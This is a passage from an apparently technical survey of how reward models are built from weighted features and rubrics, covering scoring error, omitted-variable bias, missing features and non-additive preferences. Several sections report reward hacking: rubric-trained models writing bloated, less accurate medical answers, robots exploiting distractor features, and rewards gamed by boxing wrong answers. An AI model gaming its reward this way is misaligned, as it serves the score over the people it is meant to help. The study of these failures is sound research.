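Kao and colleagues exclude negative weights because a list of rules is hard to interpret if satisfying one can lower the reward. The restriction also raised accuracy by about one percentage point. But it hides a useful warning, since a negative weight on a rule meant to describe good images would be a sign that something is wrong with the rule or its scores, much as the positive weight on sycophancy was a sign of trouble in Gemma's reward.

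The finished lists need careful reading. In one of them, three rules all require sharp, high-resolution images. Their weights are 1.05, 0.84 and 0.39, each lower than the 1.52 for the top rule, on lighting. But if the three scores rise and fall together, technical quality has a combined weight of 2.28 and matters more than lighting. Another rule, with a weight of 0.76, is that images should put composition and atmosphere ahead of literal accuracy when their overall aesthetic quality is much higher. That rule describes a trade-off between features, which the weights are supposed to express. A scorer that evaluates one image at a time will still return a probability for this rule, even though it has no clear way to determine whether the image satisfies it.

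Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, also learn a bank of rules with non-negative weights, and add a selector that picks the rules relevant to each prompt. Their method identified the better response 82.8% of the time on pairs chosen because surface cues often mislead judges. The same scoring model reached 83.1% with rubrics that people had written for each prompt, and 59.0% with rubrics it had written itself. Learned rules can therefore come very close to human-written ones at separating good responses from bad. These results are weaker evidence about any single rule, since errors in two rules' scores can cancel out in the sum.

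### Features found first and named afterwards

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) searched for features without naming them in advance. They took seven public preference datasets, removed questions with objectively correct answers, and looked for ways the two responses in a pair tend to differ.

They turned each response into a text embedding and subtracted one response's embedding from the other's. For each dataset, they trained a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, with about four active for any pair. A feature's value is positive when the first response has more of it and negative when the second does. Autoencoders for interpreting language models often have tens of thousands of features, but here larger sets mostly added near-duplicates.

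GPT-5 named each feature by reading five pairs with high values and describing what set the responses apart, for example "uses emojis". Movva and colleagues collected five descriptions per feature and tested each for *fidelity*. A second model, GPT-5 mini, read the description and 300 other pairs, and marked each pair +1 if the description fitted the first response better, −1 if it fitted the second better, and 0 if it fitted neither. Fidelity is the correlation between these marks and the feature's actual values. The researchers kept the best description of each feature and dropped the feature if that description's fidelity was not statistically significant.

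Finally, they estimated how each remaining feature relates to people's choices:

$$P(\text{first response wins}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell).$$

Here $z_j$ is the value of the feature, $\beta_j$ its weight and $\ell$ the difference in length. Annotators in many datasets favour longer responses, so without the length term, the weight of any feature that tends to occur in longer responses would also reflect that preference.

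On average, 19.6 of the 32 features passed the fidelity test, compared with 4.9 when Movva and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with principal components, a standard way of summarising data. But the test is not very demanding. With 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass, which means the description accounts for only 3% of the variation in the feature. The average fidelity was 0.33, which corresponds to about 11% of the variation. Even a perfect description would score below 1, because the marks have only three levels and GPT-5 mini makes mistakes. Movva and colleagues treat the descriptions as starting points and advise reading examples across a feature's whole range before relying on its name.

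They also tested whether the features predict choices. They measured this with AUC, which here is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random pair in which the first response won than to a random pair in which it lost. Guessing gives 0.5. Over five datasets, the features averaged 0.672 and a neural reward model averaged 0.766. On average, a few readable features achieved 67% of the neural model's improvement over guessing. The share ranged from 30% on HH-RLHF to 93% on LMArena, a site where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers.

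Some annotators in the Community Alignment dataset explained why they preferred a response. A language model compared 5,000 of these explanations with the features active in the same pairs, and 60.4% matched at least one. When the comparison used randomly chosen inactive features instead, 33.3% matched. The matching was evidently lenient, so the relevant evidence is the difference of 27 percentage points. People's explanations may also be inaccurate accounts of their choices. Three outside researchers rated all 47 of the features they looked at as interpretable and 41 as helpful. But they were judging whether the descriptions were clear, so their ratings don't show whether the descriptions were accurate.

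### Measurable and expressed preferences

Movva and colleagues distinguish between a preference dataset's *measurable preferences*, which are the features that differ between the responses people compared, and its *expressed preferences*, which are the features that predict which response people chose. If a feature never differed between the responses, we can't learn from people's choices whether they care about it.

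Developers can check which preferences are measurable before paying anyone to choose between responses, because the check requires no human choices. For example, annotators for the PRISM and Community Alignment datasets received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 different models and differed mainly in tone, style and whether the model answered at all. Community Alignment's came from a single model, prompted to produce answers with diverse values, and differed more in content, such as whether they discussed social justice or the environment. A learner could therefore get much more information from PRISM about refusals than about environmental values, whatever the annotators cared about.

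Preferences often conflict between datasets. On LMArena, refusing a request lowered a response's predicted chance of winning by 31 percentage points, the largest effect in that dataset. In HH-RLHF, complying with violent or illegal requests lowered it by 14 points. Flippant jokes raised the predicted chance of winning on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. A weight learned from one of these datasets therefore reflects who was choosing and in what setting. Mixing datasets can average opposite preferences into a weight that fits neither group.

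In a more practical test of the refusal feature, Movva and colleagues swapped the winner and loser in the 1,000 LMArena pairs where the feature was strongest, then trained a reward model on the changed data. Accuracy on the safety questions of a standard benchmark rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing gives 25%). Accuracy on the other parts, such as mathematics, did not change significantly. This is better evidence that the feature matches its name than a correlation with a language model's marks, because changing only those pairs had the effect we would expect from its name.

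Even when a feature is named correctly, its weight doesn't necessarily show how much people value what it names. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points, although 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was irrelevant to those conversations. The annotators seem to have been rejecting off-topic material, but a reward model trained on their choices might penalise sustainability even where it is relevant.

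Movva and colleagues therefore caution that their weights describe correlations, and that the features may not have caused anyone's choice. Controls can rule out some alternative explanations, but only those that somebody has thought of. On LMArena, for example, responses that avoided sexual content also tended to lose, which might have just reflected the penalty on refusals. The effect remained when the researchers controlled for refusals and when they removed every pair containing an explicit refusal.

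### A feature that measured something else

Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, describe features for which the obvious name, "signs of good reasoning", would have been wrong. They collected solutions that language models had written during reinforcement learning, 1,000 with high rewards as examples of good reasoning and 1,000 with low rewards as examples of bad reasoning. They ran these through Llama 3.1 8B and trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on its internal activations. When they kept only the features that individually told the two groups apart, the groups formed clean clusters, with a silhouette score of 0.79 (1 means fully separate and 0 means overlapping).

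Several checks suggested other explanations for the separation. Without the selection step, the silhouette score was 0.005, so much of the separation came from picking features that separated the groups. A simple classifier that used only the words in the solutions reached an AUC of 0.83, or 0.75 on solutions held back from training. Three formal cues alone (length, whether the reasoning section was closed, and whether the final answer was boxed) gave an AUC of 0.70. A boxed answer appeared in 99% of the good solutions and 69% of the bad ones. An autoencoder trained on ordinary text had no features that separated the groups.

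Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the features mostly tracked whether a solution was complete. This is somewhat uncertain, because the 0.70 has a margin of ±0.20 and the word classifier still reached 0.83 after they removed the formatting cues from the text. Something besides completeness evidently differed between the groups, but it need not have been the quality of the reasoning, and nothing in the experiment justifies calling the features "sound reasoning". If a reward used them under that name, a system could increase its reward by putting a wrong answer in a box.

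One way to avoid this problem is to fix the names before training. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reserves one coordinate of an autoencoder for each named attribute, such as length, confidence or sycophancy. Training ties the length coordinate to differences in word count, and also requires it to move in the right direction when a response is rewritten to be longer or shorter. Because each rewrite is meant to change only one attribute, it can separate attributes that usually occur together. Another part of the training absorbs whatever all the rewrites have in common, to keep it out of the named coordinates.

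Liu and colleagues used the coordinates to make five reward models less sensitive to such attributes, which raised accuracy on three tests of bias by an average of 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points. The method can only identify attributes that someone lists in advance, so unlike the autoencoder, it can't find features nobody expected.

### How closely the scores agree with people's

Even a well-chosen feature needs accurate scores, and a language model's scoring accuracy varies greatly from feature to feature. On legal questions, *LexRubric* (2026) reports that a model agreed with experts on 79% of rubric items. Its kappa was 0.59, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For long research reports, *ResearchRubrics* (2025) reports agreement of 0.72 to 0.76 on macro F1, a measure of accuracy, when the only verdicts are yes and no. Allowing partial credit lowered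 agreement by about 20 points.

Some of the disagreement between language models and experts is systematic. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three language models agreed with experts on 89% to 98% of the items that the experts considered violated, but on only 22% to 49% of those they considered satisfied. The models were much stricter than the experts, probably because they treated partly satisfied items differently.

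### What scoring error does to the weights

Suppose first that the error is random. The true strength of a feature varies across outputs with a variance of 1, and the scorer adds an independent error with a variance of 0.5. The scores then have a variance of 1.5. When two outputs differ by one point in score, on average only two thirds of that point is a real difference, and the rest is error. A regression on the scores therefore finds only two thirds of the true weight. Jerzak and Jessee (2025), in *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors*, give the general formula:

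$$\hat{w} = \frac{\sigma_f^2}{\sigma_f^2 + \sigma_u^2}\, w = \frac{1}{1 + 0.5}\, w \approx 0.67\, w,$$

where $\sigma_f^2$ is the variance of the true strengths and $\sigma_u^2$ that of the errors. As with any failed premise, more data will not help.

Scoring errors shrink some features' learned weights more than others, because some features are much harder to score. This distorts the proportions between the weights, which equal shrinkage would preserve. For example, a program can count words without error, but correctness is hard to score, so a person who cares about both will seem to care more about brevity, relative to correctness, than they do.

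Correlated features make this worse. Take the person from the first example, with weights of 2 on correctness, 1 on brevity and 0 on assertive tone. Suppose that each feature has a variance of 1, that only correctness is scored with error, and that correct answers tend to sound more assertive. Tone now carries information about correctness that the noisy score has missed, and the regression uses it. If $\rho$ is the correlation between correctness and tone, the two weights come out as

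$$\hat{w}_{\text{correctness}} = \lambda \cdot 2, \qquad \hat{w}_{\text{tone}} = \rho\,(1 - \lambda) \cdot 2, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1 - \rho^2}{1 - \rho^2 + 0.5}.$$

| | Correctness | Brevity | Assertive tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own weights | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Inferred, correlation 0 | 1.33 | 1 | 0 |
| Inferred, correlation 0.6 | 1.12 | 1 | 0.53 |
| Inferred, correlation 0.8 | 0.84 | 1 | 0.93 |

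In the last row, someone who doesn't care about tone at all appears to value it more than correctness. This person made no mistake about either answer, so the false weight comes entirely from the scorer.

Comparisons add another difficulty because the learner works with differences between two outputs. The two answers in a pair are often similar because they come from the same model, but their scoring errors may not be similar. Suppose the true strengths of a feature in the two answers each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The true difference then has a variance of only 0.4. If the errors in the two scores add up to a variance of 1, the inferred weight falls to 0.4/1.4, or 29% of the true weight. Pairs of similar answers therefore give poor estimates of the weight of a feature that is hard to score.

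These fractions hold exactly for linear regression. *Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics* (2026) points out that in other models, including the logistic model used for choices, the bias also depends on the shape of the curve, and the usual correction is only approximate. In the Bradley–Terry model, scoring error makes people's choices look noisier than they are, which lowers all the weights somewhat further, as a higher temperature would.

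Go and colleagues standardise the scores, as do Movva and colleagues. This undoes part of the shrinkage, because it divides by the standard deviation of the noisy scores, which is larger than that of the true strengths. The weight per standard deviation falls only to $1/\sqrt{1.5}$, or 82%, of its true value. Jerzak and Jessee show that a common textbook correction, which uses a second measurement of the same feature, then overshoots. In this example it would give a weight 22% too large.

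Systematic errors can do other kinds of damage. Strictness like that in the co-scientist study can lower a criterion's weight, whereas taking a tenth of a point off every answer is harmless because the constant cancels out. Suppose a scorer passes 35% of the answers that satisfy a criterion and 6% of those that violate it, roughly the middle of the ranges found in that study. If half of all answers satisfy the criterion, its weight in a linear regression falls to about 44% of the true value.

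A scorer can also respond to the wrong feature. Say the correctness score rises by half a point for every point of assertive tone, and the person choosing isn't taken in. The regression will correct for the scorer's mistake by giving tone a weight of −1, because

$$2\,(f_{\text{correctness}} + 0.5\, f_{\text{tone}}) - 1 \cdot f_{\text{tone}} = 2\, f_{\text{correctness}}.$$

The total reward is exactly right, but someone reading the weights would conclude that this person dislikes assertive answers. If tone were not on the list of features, nothing could offset the mistake, and the reward would favour assertiveness.

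Researchers can estimate random error by scoring everything twice. If the two scores have independent errors of the size assumed here, their correlation is 0.67, and dividing a standardised weight by the square root of that correlation restores its true size. Jerzak and Jessee build their correction on this idea, and in their applications it changed some estimates by as much as 50%. *When Predictions Become Regressors* (2026) develops a related method that splits the data at random. A cruder check is to add more noise to the scores, measure how much the weights shrink, and extrapolate back to zero noise. *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026) applies this check to a study of interview answers scored partly by language models. A few characteristics lost their statistical significance, but the most important one remained the most important.

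All these methods assume that the errors in the two scores are independent, but language models tend to make the same mistakes. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compares five models with three human raters. On a rubric with verifiable criteria, the models agreed with people 88% as well as people agreed with each other. On two subjective rubrics, the figures were 58% and 66%, although the models still agreed among themselves. The shared error makes two such scores correlate strongly, so the correction will be too small. Clearer instructions may not solve this. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric without reference to human labels made model judges agree more with each other but not with people. To detect a shared error, developers need people to rate the feature itself on a sample of outputs. For a feature such as correctness, those people must be able to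 tell whether an output is correct.

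## Features missing from the set

The second premise is that the list includes every feature that matters. When one is missing, the weights on the other features can change because they absorb part of its effect.

### How the other weights change

The mathematics is simplest for ratings, where a person gives each answer a number instead of choosing between two. Take the person with weights of 2 on correctness, 1 on brevity and 0 on assertive tone, and suppose the learner has no scores for brevity. Suppose also that correct answers tend to be longer, so that brevity falls by 0.5 for each unit of correctness and doesn't depend on tone. Then brevity is $b = a - 0.5c + e$, where $c$ is correctness, $a$ is a constant and $e$ is the part of brevity that correctness doesn't predict. Apart from random error, the person's rating is

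$$2c + b = 2c + (a - 0.5c + e) = a + 1.5c + e.$$

A regression of the ratings on correctness and tone therefore gives correctness a weight of 1.5 instead of 2. In general,

$$\hat{w}_{\text{included}} = w_{\text{included}} + w_{\text{missing}} \cdot \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the slope of the missing feature on the included one, holding the other included features constant. Statisticians call the second term *omitted-variable bias*. As with scoring error, more data doesn't remove it.

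The bias depends on the answers as much as on the person. If another chatbot's correct answers tend to be brief, with a slope of +0.5, the same person's estimated weight on correctness is 2.5. The estimate can even have the wrong sign. Someone with weights of (1, 3, 0) who rates the first chatbot's answers gets a weight of −0.5 on correctness, as if they preferred wrong answers. A feature nobody cares about can also get a nonzero weight. If assertive answers are briefer than equally correct mild ones, tone will seem to matter.

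These biased weights still predict ratings as well as any weights on correctness and tone could, as long as brevity keeps the same relationship to those two features. So testing the reward on more answers from the same source won't reveal the problem.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) describes a version of this bias in an experiment that trained a language model on medical questions with rubrics as the reward. When the researchers pooled all questions and stages of training, answers that satisfied more of the rubric seemed to contain no more false claims than others, or fewer. The pooled analysis left out question difficulty, and hard questions lead to both lower rubric scores and more errors. Among answers to the same question at different stages of training, higher scores went with more false claims, though the correlation was only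 0.18. In choices between two answers to the same question, the question's difficulty cancels out, but a missing property of the answers themselves, such as brevity, does not.

In the Bradley–Terry model, the weights shift in approximately the same way, with $\delta$ now relating differences in brevity to differences in correctness. But the leftover part of brevity, $e$, does more harm than it does with ratings, where it only adds noise. In a choice model, $e$ sometimes makes the person pick the less correct answer because it is briefer, and the model fits these choices as if they were careless mistakes. If $e$ is roughly normal and changes the gap in value with a standard deviation of 1, all the weights shrink by about 15%; with a standard deviation of 2, they shrink by more than a third. This happens even if the missing feature is unrelated to everything on the list. Because every weight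 shrinks by about the same percentage, their proportions mostly stay the same, and the effect resembles that of a higher temperature.

### Missing features and irrelevant ones

Including a feature that doesn't matter to the person is, in principle, less of a problem than missing one that does. With enough varied data and nothing else wrong, its weight goes to zero. In practice, irrelevant features can do considerable damage, which Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found in three simulated robot tasks in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. A feature that matters but that the person doesn't notice causes a different error, because their choices don't reflect it.

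They used a known true reward, rather than human judgement, to label 52,326 pairs of trajectories. They trained a small neural network on these preferences, then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one. In the main experiment, the network's inputs included everything the true reward depended on.

| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success with the true reward | Success with the learned reward |
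|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 82.7% | 10.0% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 99.0% | 60.3% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 97.0% | 1.3% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the robot trained on it than for the successful robot, so poor training of the robot doesn't explain the failures. In the reaching task, fast joint movement was slightly more common in good trajectories. The network gave it a small positive weight, and the robot folded its arm and spun. Joint speed was a *distractor*, a feature that had no effect on the true reward. Performance in this task worsened almost linearly as the researchers left more distractors in the input.

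In the feeding task, removing distractors didn't help, because the network had learned the wrong relationship between a relevant feature and the reward. Nearly all the training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, and the network learned to reward a lower signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of a shorter distance. As a result, the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

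Tien and colleagues also tested a missing feature by hiding the food from the reward network. In one version of the feeding task, this cut the success rate of robots trained on the learned reward from 97.3% to 4.0%. A robot trained on the true reward without seeing the food still succeeded 99.0% of the time, so it could do the task without that information when the reward was correct. The network had put too much weight on the distance between spoon and mouth and on some irrelevant joint movements, much as omitted-variable bias would predict. The robot trained on this learned reward brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way.

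These experiments used small networks and synthetic preferences, and a weighted sum of a few features can go wrong in fewer ways than a network can. The scratching task even supports using named features. Success rose sharply once the researchers gave the network a feature for whether the robot had just completed a proper scratch, which the network had not learned to detect from lower-level measurements.

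### What optimisation does to a missing feature

Omitted-variable bias concerns a fixed set of answers, but training a system on the reward changes the answers. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse the effect of such training in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point raising one attribute means lowering another. A robot maximises a reward that depends on only some of the attributes and increases with each of those.

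They first prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the reward is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the robot could lower that attribute further, use the freed resources to raise one that the reward includes, and get a higher reward.

One example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. No attribute can go below zero, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The total value is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. Suppose the system starts with 3 each for revenue and engagement and 6.4 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 18.8. If the reward covers only revenue and engagement, optimisation at first raises the total, possibly to 20. But it then continues until revenue and engagement reach 7.1 and the other two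 fall to zero, which lowers the total to 14.1.

A second theorem gives conditions under which value falls below any given level. First, for every level of value, the set of feasible states worth at least that much must be compact (closed and bounded). Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either infeasible or bad. Second, some missing attribute must be able to fall low enough. The result then holds for any algorithm the robot uses and any choice of attributes in the reward, as long as at least one is missing. Without compactness, there is at least one incomplete reward that a robot could maximise without driving value below every level.

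Compactness typically comes from diminishing returns or from further gains becoming harder to achieve. In a weighted sum, each extra unit of a feature is worth the same, so further gains have to become harder, as when each improvement in an answer's completeness takes more text than the last. The theorem also assumes that optimisation never ends, whereas developers stop training at some point and there is a limit to how bad a chatbot's answer can get. The first theorem is more relevant to chatbots because its reasoning applies to any missing feature that a system can trade for a higher score.

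Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is for the robot to hold every missing attribute constant. Any increase in reward then benefits the person, but it's hard to hold an attribute constant when nobody has listed it. The second is for the person to keep revising the reward. If the robot never wastes resources and the reward covers the attributes the person currently cares about most, relative to the resources they require, small changes are guaranteed to help. The person has to update the reward before the changes become large. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state, given suitable choices of attributes at each revision.

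### Rubrics that leave things out

In a recent test, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model, on about 12,500 medical questions, each with its own rubric of weighted criteria. To separate gaps in the rubrics from errors in scoring, they used a scoring model that agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 92% of criteria. The panel then compared answers from before and after training. It preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when given the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when judging without it.

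The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Answers nearly tripled in length. The rubrics put 90.2% of their weight on whether an answer contained something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% on whether it was free of errors or unwanted content. Listing all the ways an answer can be bloated or subtly false is much harder than listing what it should include.

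Mahmoud and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational, and they trained only one model per setting. The judges without the rubric weren't neutral, because they were instructed to rate conciseness among other qualities and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long one with several errors. Someone who cares mainly about completeness might prefer the answers that score higher under the rubric.

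*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports an even larger reversal, using medical rubrics from the same collection. Training raised a Qwen3-4B model's score on detailed criteria from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, including one that the advice to seek care must not be buried in text.

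According to the study, gaps in the rubric are not the whole explanation. Shortening the answers by 42% didn't restore the physicians' score, so the lack of a brevity criterion alone can't be the cause. When the researchers kept every criterion word for word but gave credit only for satisfying a whole group of them, the model recovered a third of the loss. This suggests that adding up separate criteria caused part of the loss, a problem that falls under the third premise.

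But the same study also finds gaps in the criteria. Before any training, the researchers edited answers and recorded how the reward changed. Adding an unnecessary high-risk medical test raised it by only 0.3 points, a smaller change than simple rewording caused, because no criterion forbade such tests. After they gave each group of criteria a *failure clause*, a condition that cancels the group's credit, the same edit lowered the reward by 5.8 points. With both grouping and failure clauses, the physicians' score reached 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1. The damage also varied by subject, and in dialogue and creative writing, judges without a rubric mostly preferred the trained models.

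Some methods are designed to repair the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects before training begins. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training in response to the model's errors, which resembles the repeated updating that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead leaves out a random subset of criteria at each step. This may make the listed criteria harder to exploit, but it can't penalise anything that no criterion covers.

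### Noticing that something is missing

A learner can suspect a gap when no set of weights explains what a person does. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, extending a conference paper from 2018, build this idea into a robot arm. The robot assumes that a person demonstrates a trajectory $x$ with probability

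$$P(x \mid w, \beta) \propto e^{\beta\, w \cdot f(x)},$$

where $\beta$ is the inverse of the temperature. Most methods fix $\beta$ in advance, but here the robot estimates it together with the weights. The researchers fix the length of the weight vector at 1, so $\beta$ measures how well the features account for the person's behaviour. If even the best weights need a low $\beta$, the list is probably missing something.

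In one example, the robot had features for efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. From a simulated demonstration that kept a cup near the table, it inferred a high $\beta$ and the right weights. It had no feature for distance from a person's body, and after a demonstration that kept the cup away from the person, its belief spread over all possible weights at the lowest values of $\beta$.

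For physical corrections, the robot compares the person's push with the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. If its only feature is distance to the table and someone twists the robot's hand to keep a cup upright, the twist also moves the hand slightly towards or away from the table. The push is much larger than that movement needed, so the robot infers a low $\beta$ and barely updates its weights. When $\beta$ was fixed, the robot learned a false weight on distance to the table and its motion began to oscillate.

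The method can fail to detect a missing feature when the known features happen to explain the person's behaviour fairly well. Bobu and colleagues warn that the robot will then mistake the gap for slight noise. Omitted-variable bias makes this limit more serious, because a missing feature that closely follows a listed one distorts that feature's weight while leaving little unexplained for the robot to notice. A missing feature unrelated to the listed ones is easy to detect because it leaves a lot unexplained, but when the feedback is ratings, it doesn't bias the weights at all.

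### Teaching or learning the missing feature

Once the robot has detected that a feature is missing, it can ask the person to demonstrate it. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* by Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), the person guides the arm from a position where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak, for example from directly above a laptop to a position away from it. Each position on this *feature trace* should have more of the feature than every later one. A trace of 39 positions, the average in their data, therefore provides 741 comparisons. A neural network learns the feature from these comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry model with feature strength in place of value. The robot then adds the feature with a weight of zero and uses the original correction to update that weight.

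On a real robot arm, with two features known and one missing, ten traces produced rewards closer to the true reward than a neural network did with more data from full demonstrations. In a simulator, 12 people unfamiliar with the method also taught usable features, but they all had technical backgrounds and the researchers had told them which features to teach. A person may not know how to demonstrate something as abstract as comfort. Spurious correlations were a problem here too, and training on both positions and orientations worked poorly, so the researchers had to train each feature on one or the other. A longer follow-up, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), extends the approach to robots that learn every feature separately before learning how to combine them.

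A feature taught this way has a name from the start, because the person knows what they are teaching. Katz and colleagues instead used a neural network to learn one extra feature from ordinary comparisons, alongside the four their driving program computes. They asked 15 drivers 100 questions each and tested the rewards on 75 new pairs. The extra feature improved accuracy by 2% to 21% for every driver except the one whose choices the original four already predicted best. With only those four, the best trajectories for different drivers were almost identical, and adding the extra feature made them more personal.

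The improvement makes the weights harder to interpret. One driver's extra feature combined heading, staying on the road, avoiding the other car and preferring the space to its left. For some other drivers, the extra feature favoured turning right, and a high weight on the original heading feature cancelled this out. Anyone reading that weight would overestimate how much those drivers cared about heading. Mehta and Losey give up readable weights altogether and learn the whole reward with neural networks that can take known features as extra inputs.

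### The cost of a longer list

Adding every feature that might matter isn't a solution either, because estimating each weight takes data. For ratings, suppose that correctness and brevity each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of −0.5, and that the random error in a rating has a standard deviation of 1. From 100 ratings, a regression estimates the weight on brevity with a standard error of about 0.12. Leaving out a feature improves the estimate of the other weight, on average, only if the missing feature's true weight is smaller than the standard error of its estimate. Brevity has a weight of 1, so it should be included. Including a feature with the same correlation but a weight of 0.05 would, on average, make the estimate of the other weight worse until there were about 530 ratings.

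This rule assumes accurate scores and a fixed set of answers. If an added feature is a distractor that happens to accompany good answers, a system in training can push it far beyond its usual range, as the spinning robot did with joint speed. If a developer leaves out a feature because its weight is only 0.05, the system can lower that feature until the loss is no longer small.

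## When features do not add up with fixed weights

The third premise is that each feature adds its weight times its strength to an answer's value, regardless of the other features and what the user asked. Decision theorists have worked out the conditions under which a preference can be written as a sum over features, but the best-known condition is not enough to guarantee a weighted sum.

### When a preference can be written as a sum

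Adding features with fixed weights requires *preferential independence*. If two answers are at the same level on some features, changing that shared level must never change which answer the person prefers. Someone who prefers a longer, more correct answer to a shorter, less correct one when both are mild must still prefer it when both are assertive. Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, use a meal to show how this condition can fail. Most gourmets prefer red wine with beef and white wine with fish, so their preference between the wines depends on the food.

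The economist Gérard Debreu proved a theorem on such sums in 1960, which Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, later generalised. Suppose a person ranks all options consistently, at least three features matter to them, and the features vary finely enough that a change in one can exactly offset a change in another. If independence then holds for every group of features, and no difference is infinitely large compared with another, some sum reproduces the person's ranking:

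$$V(x) = v_1(f_1(x)) + v_2(f_2(x)) + \dots + v_n(f_n(x)).$$

Each function $v_i$ converts the strength of one feature into value. Decision analysts, following Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, call the condition *mutual* preferential independence.

With two features, the theorem needs an extra condition on how the person's indifferences fit together. Independence is also too weak to guarantee that a sum fits the ranking when features have only a few levels, as many rubric items do. Bouyssou and Pirlot give a ranking of nine options, built from three levels on each of two features, that satisfies independence but cannot be reproduced by any sum. A program can check whether any sum fits a set of judgements, because each judgement is a linear inequality in the unknown values.

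These results concern only the order of the options. Suppose correctness and brevity are each scored 1 or 2, and a person values an answer at the product of the two scores, so the four possible answers are worth 1, 2, 2 and 4. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so a sum can put these answers in the right order. But the Bradley–Terry model predicts choices from differences in value, and taking the logarithm changes those differences. When two answers both score 1 for correctness, the briefer one is worth 1 more, so under the model the person picks it 73% of the time. When both score 2, the briefer one is worth 2 more, and the person picks it 88% of the time. A sum of separate terms for correctness and brevity would give the same percentage in both cases.

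When outcomes are uncertain, adding up features requires a stronger condition, usually called *additive independence*. The person must care only about the odds of each feature separately, not about which features occur together. In the same example, an even chance of the best or the worst answer is worth 2.5 on average, while an even chance of the two middle answers is worth 2. Both gambles give the same odds of high correctness and of high brevity, so any sum of separate feature scores would have the same average for both. This matters for training because reinforcement learning maximises the average reward over the answers a system might give.

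### Units that are worth the same

A weighted sum also requires every $v_i$ to be a straight line, so one more unit of a feature must add as much value at the top of its scale as at the bottom. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, found that this did not hold in 332,349 Tripadvisor hotel reviews, which rate six aspects of a stay as well as the stay overall. They varied the ratings for service, location and value one at a time, holding the other aspects at three stars. Raising a rating from one star to two made a clear difference to the overall rating, but raising it from four to five made almost none.

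If equal changes in a feature are not worth the same amount, the feature can be put on a curved scale so that each step is worth the same. The reward is still a sum, but a reader now needs the curve as well as the weight to interpret it. Bouyssou and Pirlot warn against setting such weights by asking people which feature is "more important", because the question makes no sense unless people are told which change in one feature to compare with which change in the other.

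Differences in scale can also distort weights that designers set themselves. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, studied rubrics with equal weights, where a language model scores each criterion by how much more likely it rates "yes" than "no". If the average gap in score between answers that meet a criterion and answers that don't is twice as large for one criterion as for another, the first criterion counts twice as much. Fan and colleagues used the correct verdicts to rescale every gap to the same size, but on one dataset this lowered the share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3%. This is partly because the model often judges criteria with small gaps poorly, and stretching those gaps also magnifies its errors.

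### A case where the sum fails

Suppose someone reading on a phone finds an answer useful only if it is both correct and brief. Brevity then matters only when the answer is correct, which violates independence. The weighted sum that best fits this person's values, by squared error, gives each feature a weight of 0.5.

| Answer | Person's value | Closest weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong and long | 0 | −0.25 |
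| Wrong and brief | 0 | 0.25 |
| Correct and long | 0 | 0.25 |
| Correct and brief | 1 | 0.75 |

The sum ranks a short wrong answer above a long wrong one, although the person is indifferent between them. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to choices between all six pairs gives almost the same weights, 0.48 each. The fitted model predicts that the person will choose the short wrong answer over the long one 62% of the time. A system trained on this reward would learn to shorten its wrong answers.

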